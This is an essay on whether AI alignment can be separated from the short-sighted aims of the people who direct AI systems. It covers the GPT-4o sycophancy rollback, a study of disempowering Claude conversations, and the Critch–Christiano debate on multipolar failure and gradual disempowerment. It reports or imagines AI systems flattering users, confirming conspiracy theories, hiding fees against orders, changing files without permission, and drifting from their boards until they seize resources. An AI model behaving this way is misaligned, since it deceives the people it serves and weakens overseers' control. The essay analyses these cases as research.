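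Later that year Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause.

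Competition evidently leaves room for some patience, though it is hard to know how much. One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been responding to something else. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. But six weeks is still shorter than that gap, and the delay does not show what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its place.

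### What "half the failure" could mean

When an AI system and its principal are both at fault, people will want to know how much of the harm comes from each. For example, a lender might use an AI system to sell loans. The lender wants as many sales as possible this quarter and doesn't care whether borrowers can repay. The system has learned to hide the fees, even though the lender has forbidden it to. Together the two faults ruin 100 borrowers. The table gives the number ruined under each combination of faults.

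| | System hides the fees | System obeys the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Lender ignores repayment | 100 | 70 |
| Lender cares about repayment | 60 | 10 |

Repairing only the system saves 30 borrowers, and reforming only the lender saves 40. Doing both saves 90, which is 20 more than the sum of the two, because either fault alone would have ruined those 20 people. The remaining 10 would have got into trouble with any loan.

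These figures don't establish that the lender is responsible for half the failure, because the lender's share depends on which fault is fixed first. Of the 90 avoidable cases, reforming the lender alone prevents 40 and repairing the system alone prevents 30, so each fault accounts for less than half. But if engineers have already repaired the system, reforming the lender prevents another 60, and if the lender has already reformed, repairing the system prevents another 50, so each fault accounts for more than half. The replacement test doesn't settle the matter either. With an obedient system, 70 of the 100 borrowers are still ruined, which makes the failure look mostly the lender's. With a reformed lender and the same faulty system, 60 are still ruined, which makes it look mostly the system's.

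Averaging over the two orders of repair makes the shares add up, assigning 50 borrowers to the lender and 40 to the system. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. It is a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't predict what any actual repair will achieve. A lender who reforms while the system stays faulty will save 40 borrowers, not the 50 in its share.

The faults can also depend on each other, as in Krueger's example when the danger is that the system will turn on people. Most of the harm then happens only if a reckless developer releases a dangerous system. Suppose that harm is 100 with both faults, 20 with either one alone and 10 with neither. Either repairing the system or reforming the developer would prevent 80 of the 90 avoidable units of harm, so people who study either fault could truthfully claim nearly the whole failure as theirs. Attributing a share such as "half" to one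 fault is useful only to someone who knows what the people working on the other fault will do.

### Flattery that users liked

The replacement test depends on knowing who the principal is and what they want. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, makes both hard to determine.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

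OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

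The model did well on OpenAI's own evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared how people responded to the old and new versions, and the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the users' approval. It released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

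OpenAI and the user are both principals here, and the replacement test gives a different result for each. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. A model that did exactly what OpenAI wanted would not have flattered anyone, so for OpenAI this was an alignment failure. But a user who clicks thumbs-up on flattery is getting what he wants at that moment. If the flattery later leads him into a bad decision, a model that did exactly what he wanted at the time would have led him there too, so for the user the failure is principal-driven.

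OpenAI's own mistake was partly due to ignorance, since nobody was measuring sycophancy before release, though testers had given a vague warning. OpenAI's account does not mention pressure from rivals, so citing competition as a cause would be guesswork.

### What users' ratings miss

OpenAI's account gives no figures on how users responded to the flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a related question on a large scale in *Who's in Charge?*, using data from Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it moves the user towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion.

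The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers read conversations only with permission. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a mild case graded as moderate counts as agreement. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total.

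Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects.

The ratings were different where there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who had acted against their own values, or had adopted judgements that were not really theirs, gave ratings well below average, probably because many of them had expressed regret. In the December sample, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then complained that it didn't sound like them. But users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings. In the same sample, some of these users had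 ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Most of them still believed the theories, so they could not have used a rating to report the deception.

The evidence is limited because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same user would have rated a more sceptical answer. Users who leave ratings may also not be typical. Still, if users noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, some sign of that should have appeared in half a million ratings.

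Instead of training a model directly on thumbs ratings, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that were especially likely to draw out disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed as the groups grew, which suggests that the model neither rewarded nor penalised them much overall. That is less worrying than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means that training on this signal would not remove the problem.

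### Users with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues model mathematically how people's choices can differ from what is good for them. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain a failure to do so. It measures how long people stay and treats longer visits as a sign that they are better off.

Each user in the model consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if the current item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If not, system 2, the thoughtful part, decides whether to stay or leave. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's benefit as the user's own.

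Let v be the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the probability that system 2 is still interested is q. The probability that an item hooks system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user stays only while items keep hooking system 1. That lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding these up gives:

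Benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit. The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
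| Harder still to put down | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees visits grow from five items to seven in both the second and third rows, but the user is better off in one and much worse off in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits leaves her with no benefit. In this example that value is 5/7, which gives visits of 7.5 items, and any further increase makes her quit at once. They think this fits a familiar pattern, in which people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

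Moreishness is not always bad. If the content that hooks system 1 is also content that system 2 enjoys more, a platform can increase both moreishness and enjoyment for a while before the user starts to lose. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has, which it can't learn from the length of visits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a restaurant knows how nutritious its food is, while a platform usually has no measure of how much good its content does. They propose combining a behavioural model like theirs with even small amounts of other data.

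This complicates the replacement test. The platform in the model has good intentions, so a system that did exactly what the platform wanted would make users happier. But no system could do that if its only data were the lengths of visits. The failure is the same as the head teacher's, and better obedience would not help. The model also fits chatbots imperfectly, because clicking thumbs-up is a judgement, even if a hasty one, while scrolling to the next video may involve no judgement.

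### Choices that survive reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues can say that their user has stayed too long because they assume that system 2's preferences are her real ones. In practice, somebody has to find out which preferences are real. Rohin Shah objected to Clarke's example of biased policing software on the grounds that even a far-sighted person might choose it. He doubted other common examples of harm from AI for the same reason, though he admitted that he knew very little about the size of the problem in the policing case. Clarke replied that such a person might overlook how choosing the software now could entrench it or set a precedent, making similar choices more likely later, when the systems are more capable and can do more harm. Shah agreed.

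The objection has some force against the findings on Claude. Someone who sends a message exactly as Claude wrote it may dislike writing such messages, and may stand by it years later. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, as well as a short-term taste for agreement. They also do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. In their view, a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters. In the December sample, they found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, about one in 5,600. That is probably an underestimate, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot what they regret. Regret is the best evidence that someone would reject a choice on reflection, but it comes late, and people do not feel it while they are still deceived.

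Anthropic might also stand by its change of policy on reflection. It argues that a far-sighted developer would do the same as long as its rivals do not slow down, and Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. If they are right, the decision was not short-sighted, even if it is part of a race that leaves everybody worse off. The plant manager and Krueger's developer may also see the consequences clearly and accept them because other people will bear them. In such cases, it does not help to ask what they would choose on reflection. Someone would have to ask the people who will be using the worn-out machines, or who would die if the one-in-a-million chance came up.

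## Whether alignment can be solved separately from principals' aims

Alignment researchers who leave the problem of short-sighted principals to other people assume separability, the claim that people can work on alignment and on principals' aims independently and solve one without the other. This is clearly true of small improvements. The engineers who stopped the lender's system from hiding fees saved 30 borrowers, even though the lender kept ignoring whether anyone could repay. It is less clear whether a full solution to alignment would turn out well in the hands of short-sighted principals, or whether anyone could govern their use of AI without such a solution.

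### The argument that alignment is not enough

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, assesses how much ten fields of AI research help to prevent risks as grave as human extinction. About half his reason for writing was a concern that alignment research is inadequate for this purpose. It mostly studies one person and one AI system, whereas he expects the hardest dangers to come from interactions among many people and many AI systems.

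A similar argument about short-sighted principals has four premises:

1. An aligned AI system serves its principal's aims, including short-sighted ones.
2. Many influential principals have short-sighted aims, or competition forces them to act as if they did.
3. Better alignment makes AI systems more useful to these principals, who therefore use them sooner and more widely.
4. Some of the resulting harm will be hard to reverse.

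If all four are true, solving alignment would still leave a risk of lasting harm.

Christiano's definition of alignment almost directly implies that aligned systems will serve their principals' short-sighted aims. This holds less strongly for a system like Claude, which Anthropic also wants to consider users' long-term wellbeing. But even Claude would probably help a sales manager who had thought about next year and still wanted to put this quarter's figures first.

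The premise about influence can hold even if most principals aren't short-sighted. If one lender in five checks whether customers can repay, the customers it turns away can go to the other four. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Some harms are much easier to reverse than others. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A society that has closed its medical schools, as in Clarke's account of dependency, could not give up AI doctors nearly as quickly, even if they were perfectly obedient.

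Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that alignment researchers should do the rest of the work. A hospital with excellent surgeons will lose patients if nobody cleans the wards, but that does not mean the surgeons should do the cleaning. A similar argument could also show that governance is not enough, since wise laws and patient companies cannot prevent harm from systems that do not follow their instructions.

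### Does safety research bring release forward?

The most disputed premise is that better alignment spreads short-sighted use. Critch gave the lowest mark for helpfulness, 1 out of 10, to research on preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, and to research on keeping systems reliable in conditions unlike their training. He thinks companies will mostly use progress in these fields to release products sooner, and he argues that this leaves societies less time to negotiate treaties on the use of AI. He extends the criticism to alignment research in general.

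Christiano replied in the discussion under Critch's essay that this seemed to assume a fixed standard of reliability that a system must meet before its developer releases it. Critch said this was more or less his assumption.

Suppose a system's reliability starts at 70 and rises by 5 points a year, or by 10 with extra research on reliability. If the company releases the system when reliability reaches 90, the extra research would bring the release forward from four years to two, but customers would get the same reliability either way.

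Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed. Suppose the system also has a speed of 60, which rises by 5 points a year, and the company releases it when reliability and speed add up to 150. The total starts at 130. Without extra research, it rises by 10 points a year, and the company releases the system after two years with reliability at 80. With the research, it rises by 15 points a year, and the company releases the system after 16 months with reliability at 83.3. The research brings release forward by eight months and also gives customers a better system.

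Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Giving reliability more weight does move Christiano's model towards Critch's. Suppose reliability counts four times as much as speed, and the standard is 390, so that release without extra research again comes after two years with reliability at 80. Extra research now raises reliability at release by only 1.1 points.

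| What the company requires | Extra research | Years until release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 90 | No | 4 | 90 |
| Reliability of 90 | Yes | 2 | 90 |
| Reliability + speed of 150 | No | 2 | 80 |
| Reliability + speed of 150 | Yes | 1.33 | 83.3 |
| 4 × reliability + speed of 390 | No | 2 | 80 |
| 4 × reliability + speed of 390 | Yes | 1.11 | 81.1 |

Research brings release forward under all three rules, so Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about how much safety comes with the earlier date. How much the lost time matters depends on what people would have done with it. Losing two years is serious if governments would have spent them negotiating, but matters little if they only start to act once a product is on sale. The product also keeps improving after release, and in the first example, with extra research, its reliability reaches 100 one year later.

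The required standard could also change. Another reader pointed out that better alignment techniques might make it easier for the public to insist on better products. Suppose the extra research lets a regulator raise the required reliability from 90 to 100. The company would then release after three years at a reliability of 100, which is sooner and safer than releasing after four years at 90. Without the research, the same rule would delay release for six years, and the company could more easily persuade people that the rule was impossible to meet.

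Both models measure reliability from the company's point of view, which matters when the company is short-sighted. The lender considers a sales system reliable if it gets loans signed and obeys instructions. Christiano's extra 3.3 points would make the system less likely to hide fees against the lender's orders, and so protect some borrowers. They would not protect borrowers whom the lender is willing to ruin, and the system would reach those borrowers eight months earlier. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't refute the premise on this point, but the premise doesn't establish whether the gains outweigh the harm.

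Krueger adds that improving alignment may at first increase danger, an argument he calls the "ditch of danger". Developers have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work while remaining untrustworthy, and the temptation to release it becomes huge. On this view, a little alignment research could be worse than none, though a great deal could be better than either. Krueger thinks people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

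### When a test holds back a release

Alignment work can also give a company a reason to delay a release. For example, a developer might test a new model shortly before launch and find that it sometimes goes beyond its task, such as by changing files without permission. The developer might then shelve the release.

Testing whether systems behave as intended is part of alignment research, and here the result seems to have changed a principal's decision. A company that could not test for such behaviour might have released the model without knowing about it. The decision also fits Critch's picture of a standard that a product must reach. If that picture applies, the next advance in alignment will bring the release closer. Press reports of an internal decision cannot establish how much weight OpenAI gave to safety and how much to its reputation or legal position.

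Some alignment tests look for systems that exceed their instructions. A model that helped a lender sell ruinous loans would pass such a test if it stayed within its scope. These tests can therefore restrain a principal who doesn't want a disobedient system, but they don't show what the principal intends to do with an obedient one.

### Systems that fit into society

Critch's positive proposal concerns AI systems that already obey their users. He argues that giving everyone such a system increases their individual agency but does not automatically make society healthier. For example, two neighbours quarrelling over a fence might each get a tireless AI lawyer that does exactly what its client wants, which makes the quarrel longer and more expensive.

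He thinks AI systems should fit into society as well as serve their users. They should be transparent, and people other than the user should be able to see that they are beneficial and fair. The neighbours' lawyers, for instance, might have to show each other how they reached a proposed settlement. Otherwise, he expects people to fight over what the systems are doing and whose interests they serve. He would build in these features from the start rather than hope that systems without them will realise their users want them to change.

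Critch also expects aligned systems to make society so complicated and fast that people can no longer follow it. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account, and he doubts that current legal norms could keep such an economy stable.

Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain after people had solved alignment, but he saw familiar ways of dealing with them. Organisations can use the same techniques as individuals, so companies and governments could have AI systems that serve them. Systems that represent individual people could take part in markets and democracies. If people can't keep up with society, the remedy seems to be systems that help them understand it and look after their interests, and building those is again a matter of aligning one system with one person.

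This reply is persuasive against the idea that aligned AI would leave people with no way to coordinate. It is weaker against short-termism, because the institutions Christiano would rely on already suffer from it. A board that manages from quarter to quarter will still do so with loyal AI systems. Christiano did not claim otherwise, and he counted improving institutions in anticipation of AI among the most important things anyone can do for the world. He expected most of this work not to look like AI research.

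The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy restated the disagreement by separating "atomic" alignment, between one system and one user, from "social" alignment, between all AI systems and society. If both lag behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing people value. If only social alignment lags, a small group might take power, or rival factions might go to war. If both keep up, the result could be good for everyone.

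Christiano asked what technical work on social alignment would achieve in the middle case, and why a group that had gained power would use techniques designed to share it. The second question also applies to Critch's systems. A company that does not care about outsiders has no more reason to buy a system that treats them fairly than to treat them fairly itself. Critch answers that a working technique makes it easier for governments, employees and the public to demand its use. His technical proposal therefore depends on at least one of these groups having enough power to insist.

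### Multipolar failure

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how a multipolar world, one with several AI-enabled powers and no single dominant one, might go wrong without any one person or machine causing the disaster.

In Andrew Critch's Production Web story, companies buy software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities come to trade mostly with one another, and their former workers receive generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Directors cannot tell whether their companies are still serving people. By the time everyone is sure that they aren't, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually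 use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues when a participant drops out and in which it matters little who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and she soon rejoins them, and persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading her alone. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop the Production Web, because competitive pressure would remain. Critch wants people to reduce that pressure as well as give AI systems better aims.

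Several readers objected that the companies in Critch's story were simply misaligned. Critch himself describes their real objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned for productive business. Christiano asked why systems loyal to shareholders would stop delivering anything to them, and why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain the danger to the board.

Critch replied that the board would already have told its AI chief executive to go faster. In his scenario, the board at first meets regularly with the system to correct its course, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. The system may warn that it will drift away from what the directors want, and they tell it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one. Christiano answered that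 keeping the directors content while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment.

They disagree partly about what "alignment" means, since Critch treats it as a matter of degree and thinks that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. In his 2020 essay, he calculates that if AI systems take a risky step a million times, and each step has a 99.99994 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster every time is only about 55 per cent.

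Easier and better alignment would still help the board, because a system that drifted less would need fewer meetings. Critch conceded that it would make cutting the meetings less tempting, but he thought that work on how companies and countries reach agreements would do more good. The Production Web is therefore poor evidence that alignment does not reduce the danger, but it does show how a competitive principal can choose less control than alignment research could give it.

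Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would win quickly. He imagined an economy where owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on things people value. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, roughly a third. Critch was concerned about the early years, when a more automated business culture might gain small advantages over others, each too slight to alarm a regulator, until the others felt they had to copy it.

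Another participant thought governments would step in. He argued that the leading powers regulate companies and even invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that extinction was coming. He thought aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to give up control of their AI until people died out.

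The appeal to governments is much less reassuring for ordinary short-termism. Leaders have an overwhelming personal reason to prevent everyone's death, but less reason to stop companies from running down pensions or public trust when the damage will show only after they leave office. An aligned adviser could tell a prime minister about that damage accurately, and she might still do nothing.

### Gradual disempowerment

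A more recent version of the argument allows for a final catastrophe of the kind Critch described but does not depend on one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Citizens steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems depend on their labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century.

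If AI systems replace that labour, much of this influence disappears. Workers lose the income that lets them steer the economy as customers, and their strikes no longer have any effect. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to care about citizens' skills or opinions. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Police forces and armies staffed by machines would also have no people who might refuse an order.

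Short-term incentives drive much of the change. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions risks losing to one that doesn't. If employers expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. People might still live well for a long time in a growing economy and lose only their influence over its direction. In worse cases, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

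Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one often moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of employers, while the state stops depending on them. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, since each system could follow its instructions perfectly while society as a whole moved away from what people want. They also conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

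Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He knew of no version that avoided both and seemed as likely as AI systems seizing power or people using AI to stage a coup. If people own the AI systems and the systems are loyal, the owners keep their influence, and taxes can pass some of the proceeds to others.

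In the discussion, Kulveit replied that institutions would align AI systems with the institutions' own interests, which can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. He cited Britain's tax authority, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and how he spent it. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer makes those decisions. Another reader objected that British kings lost their power openly and violently, since Charles I went to war with Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. He thought the nearest equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the others surrendering, which is the traditional story of AI takeover.

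The objection weakens the comparison more than the argument, since an office can lose influence without a war. But Davidson's point remains strong where people can say who owns the systems and what the owners want. One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a reply that depends on the owners being short-sighted. Some owners might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI systems do as they please afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. The systems need not be misaligned until the hundred years are over, and the owners would have consented to that misalignment.

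*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption that such stories share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs defending, because people who lose their income and influence may stop buying, vote against the companies, or block data centre construction, and any of these could slow progress.

### Whether aligned AI could undo the damage

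Some critics of Christiano's 2019 essay about proxies were more hopeful than he was. One thought half-successful alignment would not last, because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI. This critic also expected them to largely reverse harms such as the manipulation that social networks use to increase clicks. Another expected AI to improve people's reasoning, so that they would notice when a proxy had stopped tracking what they cared about.

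Alignment research could reduce harm from short-sighted principals without their help if the people being harmed have loyal AI systems of their own. A borrower's assistant could read the loan contract, find the hidden fees and advise him not to sign. Such systems do less for people who don't know they need help, such as the users who believed the conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed and rated those conversations highly. They do nothing for people who have no part in the choice. If Mark sees that his recommendation system increases polarisation and decides to carry on, even an excellent assistant could explain how to fix it only if he asked.

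Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as problems appear, because they would have time to study it and to use powerful AI against it. A seizure of power by AI systems, or by people using them, might instead become obvious only when it was too late to resist. Davidson also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because such AI might handle complicated problems better than people do and so increase people's effective control.

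Much depends on whether people can see the damage. Christiano and Clarke both feared that the proxies would keep people's statistics looking good while things got worse. By the time the harm is plain, the companies that profit will have more money to defend themselves. A defender of the disempowerment argument imagined a wise and honest AI system advising that the government needed drastic reform, but adding that the system could not help with anything unlawful. Legal routes would still be open, but they are slow and run through the institutions that need reforming.

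### Why alignment might have to come first

Many people who accept that alignment is insufficient still want to solve it first, because institutions cannot govern systems that nobody can align. A law requiring companies to build AI that does not deceive customers achieves little if no engineer knows how to build it. In the discussion of Critch's essay, Daniel Filan argued that alignment solutions appear necessary but not sufficient for existential safety. Another reader gave an example in which better cooperation depends on alignment. An AI system might help two people write a mutually beneficial contract within limits set by a third, but a system that only roughly did what people wanted might not be good enough for this.

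Rohin Shah argued that most regulation of AI companies will require their systems to have some loosely defined property, such as fairness. Engineers then have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and ensure that it still does so in new situations. Much of that work is alignment research, so the priority argument is convincing for rules of this kind.

Some rules for AI do not require new alignment techniques. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that such companies must document every step of development and quality control. A regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market if it finds the process inadequate. He thought governments could apply the same measures to powerful AI systems without any technical innovation. They could also refuse permission to build a system at all, which may be the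 most sensible choice if nobody can align it. So institutions can govern unaligned systems to some extent by controlling who builds and sells them.

The priority argument is also weaker if companies will solve alignment for their own reasons. Critch thought companies had strong incentives to make systems do what they wanted, and wrote that he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying. Shah agreed about the incentives, but still estimated a 10 per cent risk of an existentially bad alignment failure if people who care about the long-term future did nothing extra. He was more optimistic than Critch about how existing governance would cope.

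Even where governance depends on alignment, people can work on both at once. Suppose engineers need five years to make systems that can satisfy a treaty, and governments need ten to negotiate and ratify it. If the negotiators wait for the engineers, the treaty takes effect in 15 years, but if both start now, it takes effect in ten. Most of the negotiators' early work, such as agreeing on inspections and who pays for them, would not depend on the engineers' results. Krueger compares AI with climate change, which governments have not solved despite roughly 40 years of scientific agreement. If AI treaties take a similar time, a working alignment method could be ready decades before anyone has agreed on how principals may use it.

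## Comparative advantage: who has the tools for which part

Alignment and governance can advance at the same time, but nobody can work full-time on both at once. An alignment researcher who worries about short-sighted companies may wonder whether to leave her field to study how to change them, especially if she would be good at it. Economists apply the idea of comparative advantage to choices like hers, an argument that goes back to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

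Someone has an absolute advantage in a task if she can do more of it than another person in the same time. She has a comparative advantage if she gives up less other work than that person to do the same amount of it. Suppose that in a year an alignment researcher can produce either 10 units of training work (better ways of getting AI systems to do what people want) or 4 units of incentive work (better rules about pay, liability or competition). An economist can produce either 1 unit of training work or 2 units of incentive work.

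| | Training work in a year | Incentive work in a year | Training work lost for each unit of incentive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Economist | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The researcher is better at both training work and incentive work. But she gives up 2.5 units of training work for each unit of incentive work she does, while the economist gives up only half a unit, so the economist should do the incentive work. Together they then produce 10 units of training work and 2 of incentive work. If the researcher did the same 2 units of incentive work instead, it would take her half the year and leave time for only 5 units of training work. The economist, moved to training work, would add 1, for a total of 6 instead of 10.

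This shows who should take up incentive work first, but how much of it is worth doing depends on its value relative to training work. If a unit of incentive work is worth less than 0.5 units of training work, both should do training work. If it is worth between 0.5 and 2.5 units, they should divide the tasks, and above 2.5 even the researcher should move to incentive work.

If no economist takes the job, the researcher should still switch only if a unit of incentive work is worth more than 2.5 units of training work. That is now more likely, because the first improvements to a bad rule usually matter more than later ones. Suppose the first 2 units of incentive work are worth 5 units of training work each, and later ones are worth 1. If an economist does the first 2, the researcher should stay in training work. If no economist does, she can spend half a year on incentive work, worth 10 units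 of training work, and the other half on training work, which yields 5 more. The total is 15, compared with 10 if she does only training work and 12 if she does only incentive work.

In the discussion under Critch's 2020 essay, Vanessa Kosoy listed what priorities should depend on: how fast each kind of work would progress without extra help, how hard each is, whether one has to wait for the other, and how bad life would be for everyone else if a small group controlled well-aligned AI. People disagree about these factors. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment anyway should therefore put a high value on incentive work.

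### Christiano and Martin on who should improve institutions

In the same discussion, Christiano wanted people to improve institutions, which he rated highly, and to make AI better at tasks that would help guide society well. But he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do either. Critch had suggested that computer scientists work on computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions such as voting.

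In the example above, the person who is best at incentive work has an absolute advantage in it but should not do it. Christiano's conclusion is more convincing if one also considers the alignment research that computer scientists would otherwise be doing. Few other people can do that research, so computer scientists give up a lot by leaving it, even if they would make good reformers.

Sammy Martin, another participant, thought people should do the research before deciding whether AI needs the same governance improvements as everything else. He imagined researchers studying how AI systems behave in social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. They might find that advanced systems tend to coordinate in some damaging way that a particular new regulation could prevent. An economist who had studied only people would have no reason to look for that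 tendency.

Christiano agreed that it would be premature and said he was not arguing for putting all hopes on alignment. He wanted to understand why Critch considered computational social choice so much more important than other fields. Martin's point is strong for failures that come from how AI systems interact, but weaker for ordinary short-termism, because we don't need experiments on AI systems to learn that a manager with an annual bonus neglects the year after.

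### Whether anyone else will take the job

Comparative advantage is a good guide only if the other person responds to what you do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates this with a charity that has room for one researcher and one person in outreach. Carlie would contribute 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would contribute 1 or 4. Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8. But if Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing there and should do research, where she adds 2.

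Markets produce this kind of response through prices. Where prices don't reflect how much good a job does, 80,000 Hours thinks the response depends on whether people know what the group needs, will act on it, and agree about what is best. Economists and alignment researchers belong to different professions and often disagree about how much AI matters, so their response is likely to be weak. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay on hiring, adds that job applicants seldom know who else is available and that, in its author's experience, the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

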